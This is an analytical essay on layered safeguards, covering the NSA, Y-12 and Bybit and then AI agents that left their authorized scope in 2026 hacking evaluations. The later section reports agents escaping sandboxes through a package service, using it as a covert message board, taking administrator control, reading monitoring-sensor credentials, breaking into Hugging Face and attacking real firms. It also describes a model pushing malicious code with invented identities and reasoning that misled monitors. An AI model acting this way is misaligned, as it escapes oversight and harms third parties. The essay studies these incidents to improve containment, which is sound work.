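At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside the rooms, so two people could follow the entry rule and still reach machines that neither had any reason to touch. The agency did worse at reducing the number of privileged users. It withdrew access from some users and made them apply again, then reported the resulting count as a reduction, although it had no reliable earlier figure to compare it with. The number of privileged users later rose.

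The agency replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency and that its layers together had significantly reduced the risk. The auditors accepted that it had reduced some risks, but found no plan for checking whether a measure was complete. They concluded that the agency had not fully met its aim of making insider theft harder (Government Executive, 2017).

Two years later the agency's own inspector general examined the two-person rule again. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reports that the agency had still not properly implemented the rule for data centres and equipment rooms, and Engadget's *NSA has yet to fix security holes that helped Snowden leaks* dates that finding to the end of March 2018. The agency had a large budget and a strong motive to finish the work, but had not done so nearly five years after the leak. Its progress since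 then is unclear. The case provides little evidence about whether the rule works, because the agency never fully applied it during those years.

### Three protesters at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons. Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences around the storage building and defaced its wall. One was an 82-year-old nun, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

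The protesters had no permission, but the people guarding the site had the authority to order a repair, send a patrol or raise an alarm. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department in charge of Y-12, had divided that authority. One contractor ran the alarms and cameras, and another supplied the guards. Federal officials said they could no longer make the first contractor repair a fault if it had reported the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look.

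Eight years before the Y-12 intrusion, Sagan argued that people neglect one safeguard because they count on another. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) is detailed enough for a rough test of that argument.

| What went wrong | Did people rely on another layer? |
|---|---|
| A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months | Yes. Officials accepted guards as a substitute |
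| The guard contractor had ended nightly interior patrols and cut others | Partly. Headquarters cited new technology and a changed site, and contractors cited money |
| Builders had left out an extra barrier used elsewhere on the site | Disputed. One official cited the building's other defences, and others cited the budget |
| An officer missed the protesters although a movable camera showed them | No. The officer overlooked them, using a camera that the rules did not allow for this job |
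| Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside | Unclear. False alarms may have made officers complacent |
| Guards heard hammering on the wall and did not investigate | No. They took the protesters for maintenance workers |

Sagan's argument fits the managers better than the guards. The site treated each layer as a reason to weaken the other, leaving cameras unrepaired because it had guards and reducing patrols partly because it had technology. Money could instead explain the missing barrier and the reduced patrols, and we can't tell from the inspector general's inquiry which explanation is right. The guards' mistakes that night look more like inattention and poor communication, and guards who distrust an alarm because it is so often false are not relying on it.

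The layers also shared a reporting system that hid their faults. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the faults' combined effect. Headquarters received quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments, and it rated Y-12 among its better sites. Equipment testers checked only that a device was sending a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. In May 2012 a separate Energy Department office had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it had reviewed only the alarm system. Even if that finding was correct, it was little evidence that anyone would respond to an alarm.

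After the intrusion, the site reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and began repairing them, though one failed again within days. The site also worked to reduce false alarms and added barriers. The National Nuclear Security Administration moved the guards under the contractor that ran the equipment. That should improve coordination, but it also means that one organization can neglect both layers.

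The site's checks on its guards had a similar weakness. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General later reported that, during an inspection after the intrusion, an inspector found a copy of the next day's guard test in the patrol vehicle of his escort, a guard company official. The inspectors had to rewrite the test. Three years after the break-in, the inspector general audited the security improvements again, and POGO, a watchdog group, concluded that protecting the site still seemed an afterthought.

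### Three signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was moving customers' money out of a *cold wallet*, an account whose keys a company keeps offline. The transfer needed approval from the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives. It looked routine, and all three approved it. Thirty minutes later the chief financial officer called Zhou to tell him the money was gone, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), which carries a New York Times interview with him. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean government.

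The three executives held real authority and each signed with a separate key, so someone who stole one key or bribed one executive could not have moved the money. But they all prepared their approvals through the same service, made by a company called Safe, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains. The attackers had altered what that service displayed, so the executives saw an ordinary transfer when they approved a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signing devices might have been a second source of information, but they did not display the full meaning of what the executives were signing.

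The three executives shared the same false picture of the situation, so whatever convinced the first would probably convince the others. A fourth signature would have added almost no protection. Pairs in the double-checking experiments had the same problem when they watched the same screen, even though, unlike the executives, they had the information needed to catch the error in front of them.

The wallet correctly verified that the key holders had approved the data, but a digital signature cannot establish that the signer understood it. Bybit had separated the keys, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised, but the key holders relied on the same information, so one deception was enough.

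Responsibility for this is disputed. Investigators from the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no compromise of Bybit's own, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Bybit maintains in *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) that it had followed the industry's best practices. But Zhou's team had noticed three or four months earlier that Safe did not work well with the company's other security systems, and he told the New York Times that they should have moved to another product, according to Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*. Even if the fault began at Safe, Bybit had chosen to have every approver rely on one supplier's display.

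Trail of Bits recommends that signers check each transaction with a separate program on a separate machine, and compare the result with what the signing device displays. It also suggests restricting where a wallet may send money and delaying large transfers. The firm sells reviews of such safeguards, and it acknowledges that parts of its account of Bybit's practices are inference. The advice is still sensible, because each measure would catch something that an extra signature would miss. But a delay needs to be paired with a separate check. Bybit's staff discovered the theft because the money had left, so an hour's delay would not have helped if everyone had continued to trust the same display.

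Bybit says it completed nine security audits within a month and adopted more than 50 new measures. Security experts now supervise the whole approval process, and the company protects its keys better. Better key protection would not have helped in February, because the attackers did not need to steal a key. The experts could help if they read the transaction from a source the signers don't use, but Bybit does not specify in its announcement whether they do.

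### Common causes and different remedies

In Iowa and at Bybit, the safeguards were not independent because they relied on the same source, a contract in Iowa and a display at Bybit. At Y-12, the people responsible for one layer did less because another layer existed. The NSA had too few working limits on a person it trusted. A second person would have added real protection there, whereas the second and third people at Bybit added little. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the Bybit theft that approval by several people is useless, or from the Snowden leak that it is always enough.

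In at least three cases, somebody had information that could have prevented the failure. Coalfire had once heard that the courts did not control the courthouses, Y-12's managers had a daily list of broken equipment, and Bybit's staff had noticed trouble with Safe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because organizations that never suffer a disaster also ignore warnings, and nobody counts those. Still, it suggests that the person who hears such a warning should have the power to halt the work until someone has answered it.

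The operators' intentions also differed. De Mercurio and Wynn thought they were within their scope, and Bybit's executives thought they were approving an ordinary payment, so accurate information would probably have stopped them. It would not have stopped Snowden, who had to be constrained by a limit he could not remove. The Y-12 protesters were outsiders, and stopping them required guards who responded.

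The power to intervene mattered as much as the limits. The sheriff in Iowa stopped the testers at once, but he kept them in jail after their client had vouched for them. Guards at Y-12 could have stopped the protesters but did not recognize what they were seeing. Bybit's executives could have refused to sign the transfer, but once they had all approved it, nobody at the company could reverse it.

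## When AI agents left their authorized scope in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that were authorized to attack only practice targets broke into the systems of real organizations. The agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer or an outside tester measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses. Developers usually switch off a model's safeguards against hacking for these tests, because the safeguards would hide what the model can do. Outsiders' safety then depends on containment (the measures that keep an agent inside the test environment) and on what the agent does if containment fails.

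Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that built the models. These companies know the most about what happened, but they have reputations to protect.

### One package service at OpenAI

OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking exercises, in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them use its own copy of Artifactory, a service that fetches software packages from outside and stores them. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report explains how agents used this service to get out of the sandboxes.

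Artifactory connected runs that looked separate, because agents could leave files on it and many of them logged in with the same credential. In May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added notes of their own, using the service as a message board. The shared credential already gave them the access they needed to do this. By 26 May, agents were exploiting a flaw in the same service to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. A month later, they used the shared credential and another flaw to become administrators of the service.

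OpenAI had several chances to stop the work.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | Agents went on using Artifactory to reach outside |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
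| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found an unauthorized user and other signs of a takeover | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Nothing new | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

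The monitoring worked on 27 June, though the alert came a day after agents had gained administrator access. Responders found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. The next safeguard, deciding how to respond, failed. The on-call staff knew enough to call for a stop, but apparently no rule required them to. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July.

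The repairs removed the shared credential from new runs and closed the flaws that responders had found. But agents could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed, agents were online again. They also built a new message board out of folder names. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly, and the agent then went through Artifactory instead. The network controls worked as designed, but they allowed traffic from Artifactory, which agents could exploit, so a flaw in Artifactory defeated both safeguards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cited this incident as a failure to check every request, and the timeline supports that reading.

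The agents were looking for answers to their exercises and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's website, and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. The exposed credentials made some of this possible, but nobody with the authority to permit it had done so.

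Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when the two companies compared credentials and other evidence. As with the sheriff's office in Iowa, the safeguard that worked belonged to the party whose authority the operator had violated.

The alert of 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Agents running a different model had found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used it to become administrators again. They kept working while responders investigated. Less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If agents had used these credentials to stop the sensors from reporting, OpenAI could have lost track of the attack. Responders began stopping the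 runs almost three hours after the agents read the secrets.

### OpenAI's case for independent controls

OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls that cover prevention, detection and limiting damage, and that designers should assume agents will attack the controls themselves. The company reasons that agents would then have to defeat all the controls at once. That is too optimistic, because these agents had two months and a message board that preserved each discovery for the next run, so they could defeat controls one at a time. Independent controls help most if somebody stops the work when the first one fails, as the nuclear engineers' rule about missing layers requires.

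OpenAI's plan changes both the network and the response. High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have separate network limits, and further controls are meant to keep an agent from changing its own limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. These changes address the shared dependency better than the early July repairs did, provided that no single administrator account can change both sets of limits.

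The new response rules reverse the default of 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they are paged about a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is developing tools to halt every run of a given evaluation and to end a run automatically if nobody answers. It also intends to specify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it. The changes are sensible, but several were still under development when OpenAI described them.

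OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after learning what the attack looked like, so the monitor might do worse against a new kind of attack.

### A false premise at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified the affected organizations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments were involved. The two organizations it managed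 to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information called a flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have internet access. The prompt also did not list the systems in scope.

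Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, adds a fourth incident, which happened in January. The table describes the most closely studied of the four Opus 4.7 runs and the single run in each of the other incidents.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Whom the model attacked | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | An unrelated third party | It used up its allowance of text |
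| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that involved publishing software | Whoever installed its malicious package, including a security company | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Unrelated systems nearby on the network | It recognized a real company and stopped |

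Anthropic considers the damage caused by Opus 4.7 the most serious, because the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems before the public software registry removed it about an hour after publication.

The safeguard that failed was the configuration of the test environment. The assumption that there was no internet access had also replaced other safeguards, because a list of permitted targets and network monitoring during tests seemed unnecessary if nothing outside was reachable. The model's judgment relied on the same assumption, which the prompt repeated. This was a common-cause failure in which the shared weakness was a false belief rather than a machine.

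Anthropic and Irregular could both have stopped the runs, but neither knew that the internet was available. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so live monitoring would have given them plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

When the early version of Opus 4.6 found that its target was unreachable, it issued a command to abandon the task, but a misconfigured harness ignored the command. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a stranger's machine. Anthropic later replayed part of the internal research model's run with an added instruction explaining how to end the task without penalty. The model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The replays cover only one model and one situation, but a working exit takes little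 effort to provide, and a firm can easily test it before an exercise starts.

The first review missed the January incident because its automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring about similar incidents but less so about unfamiliar ones, because a model reviewing its own company's models may share their mistakes.

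### The remedies of 31 August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had by then paused outside evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

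Organizations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards now also have rules. They should keep the test environment off the internet by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before the real runs, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that the exercise has a solution. A monitor given the authorized scope should watch each run and end it if the model leaves that scope. Tests that need the internet require a separate discussion with Anthropic.

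Anthropic also wants prompts to use instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to distrust what it sees. However, instructions can lose their effect during a run. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. A scope statement at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end, so the gate still has to enforce the scope.

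### Monitors that read the agent's reasons

Anthropic tested whether several of its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The classifiers that protect its public models would have blocked all three, but mostly because they react to any hacking exercise. They would be of little use for monitoring an authorized penetration tester because they would also block the tester's legitimate work.

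The results for two other monitors are more useful. Auto mode's classifier evaluates each action before it happens. The other monitor checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the later review would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
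| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model described the harm itself |

Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were a simulation, which led the reviewing monitor to treat the attack as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. This result supports XBOW's decision to hide an agent's reasons from its Guardian. But the internal research model's case suggests that hiding reasoning can also make harm harder to detect, because that model's reasoning contained the clearest evidence of harm.

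A security firm could run two monitors, only one of which has access to the agent's reasoning, and pause the work if either flags a problem. This would cover each monitor's weakness but probably raise more false alarms. OpenAI should also test its new monitor against misleading reasoning, since it processes similar material.

### Gemini and the UK government's test

Google's case is much less well documented. Raftari (2026) found no technical report from Google and relies on statements that Google and Irregular gave to journalists, in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*. In May 2026, during an evaluation by Irregular, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real organizations. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly available credentials it had found in the other two. Google said that the model believed the sites were in scope, that it stopped in all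 three cases, and that the organizations had been notified.

The safeguard again failed because the test environment had an internet connection it was not supposed to have. Google and Anthropic are competitors with separate models and staff, but both relied on Irregular's environments. In both companies' tests, a fictional target also shared a name with a real company. Raftari cautions that these similarities do not establish a common technical cause. They do suggest that an AI company can't treat an outside evaluator as an extra layer of protection without checking the evaluator's work.

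Gemini's decision to stop limited the damage, but it came after the unauthorized entry. A gate that checked each target against the signed scope before allowing a login could have prevented the entry, regardless of the model's own assessment. Google and Irregular could have halted the runs, but the public statements do not make clear whether anyone was watching them.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It also invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. Anthropic said the attack did not succeed. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks,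 targeted real GitHub project in test* summarizes the findings, which the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October.

The model had open internet access, so the network did not confine it to the exercise, and it did not stay within scope on its own. The institute could have ended the test, but it's unclear when its staff first saw what the model was doing. The maintainer was a separate safeguard who could refuse the code and had no stake in the evaluation. The model attacked that independence by using invented identities to support the change. Support from several people is reassuring only if they are different people, and one agent controlled all of these identities.

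In its later investigation, the institute repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it could cause harm and then continued. Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays. Three other models began it in 0 to 13 percent of theirs.

### Containment or conduct

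Anthropic's account of its incidents changed within six weeks. On 30 July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the training meant to make a model behave as people intend. It argued that the models could reasonably mistake real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told they were offline. On 31 August, the company blamed both operations and alignment. By 9 September, it thought it had trusted the models' statements about their own beliefs too readily.

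In replays of the incident, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during its attack, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1 percent of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It dropped its original route of attack only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

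The July account had also expressed cautious optimism because the internal research model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, which shows that one good decision in a single run is weak evidence of how a model will usually behave.

Those who see containment as the main failure can point out that Anthropic still believes none of its four incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. People can also inspect a network before a test, but nobody can yet reliably measure a model's conduct. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Its newer models do better in simulations but still misbehave. In an exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos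 5.1. Anthropic warns that these figures depend heavily on how it built the simulation.

The argument for safeguards on how models behave starts with OpenAI's agents, which broke through containment that was supposed to be closed. The British test gave the model internet access by design. The wide gap between models in the replays suggests that training matters a great deal. In preliminary tests, OpenAI also found that the instructions and harness of its public products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

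OpenAI's own findings make its incident look less accidental than the company suggests. It calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Out-of-bounds probing also became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the main model, and training had sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI had therefore unintentionally trained a persistent model to look for ways around its limits, then given it tasks that it could not complete within them.

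The two companies now say that containment and the models' conduct both failed. The job determines which deserves more effort. A practice exercise rarely needs the internet, so an isolated network can protect third parties from nearly anything the model tries, as long as the network stays isolated. A penetration test of a live web shop needs some connection, so the agent's conduct matters whenever the list of permitted addresses is wrong. Even then, a low rate of misconduct is not enough if the firm runs the model many times.

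### A five-layer proposal

Raftari compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases and argues that the phrase "rogue AI" hides the causes that engineers can fix. Raftari proposes a *Boundary Assurance Stack* of five layers, with a named person accountable for each evaluation. The right-hand column below matches each layer to a failure it might have prevented.

| Layer | What it requires | Failure it addresses |
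|---|---|---|
| Executable scope and safe exit | A signed list of targets that software can enforce, and a working way to give up | The abort command that failed at Anthropic |
| Least capability | Separate, short-lived credentials for each run, and only the tools it needs | The shared credential at OpenAI |
| Independent containment | Network limits that the agent's environment cannot change | The route through Artifactory |
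| Monitoring of behaviour and effects | Checks on actions across all runs, without relying on the agent's reasoning | The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled |
| Response and accountability | Stop conditions fixed in advance, and people who can halt all related runs | The decision of 27 June at OpenAI |

Raftari also proposes scoring six aspects of an evaluation's safeguards from 0 to 1, then taking either the lowest score or, if failures are roughly independent, their product. Six scores of 0.9 give 0.9 by the first method and 0.53 by the second. Multiplication makes sense for parts that must all work, but it is wrong for backup layers. A seventh safeguard with a score of 0.9 would lower the total to 0.48, although a backup should normally make the system safer. Taking the lowest score avoids this problem, but a good backup doesn't raise the result.

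Raftari states that nobody has tested the proposed stack. The paper lists seven hypotheses for future experiments. One is that a scope enforced by software will lead to fewer unauthorized actions than a scope written in ordinary language. Another is that a safe exit will reduce attempts to break out of unsolvable tasks. Anthropic's replays support this hypothesis in one case. A third is that stop rules fixed in advance will shorten the time between detecting a problem and containing it.

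The planned experiments would add the layers one at a time and then together, which could show how much each contributes. Published tests of gates such as Parallax don't measure this. Raftari also lists results that would count against the proposal, including ordinary controls working as well for less money and monitors raising too many false alarms. Three sets of incidents from companies with different disclosure practices can suggest which safeguards to test, but they can't show that this combination works.

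### Outside investigators

Two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said the two would publish their own report. For the four Anthropic incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The investigation was initially set to last eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

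Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have, for use in safety reviews, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Broad access matters because a reviewer who sees only the files a company selects will miss whatever the company has missed. Anthropic had already found the fourth incident while preparing files for METR. But the company under review grants the access, which may limit the reviewers' independence. They would be a stronger safeguard if they could choose which runs to examine and publish their findings without the company's approval.
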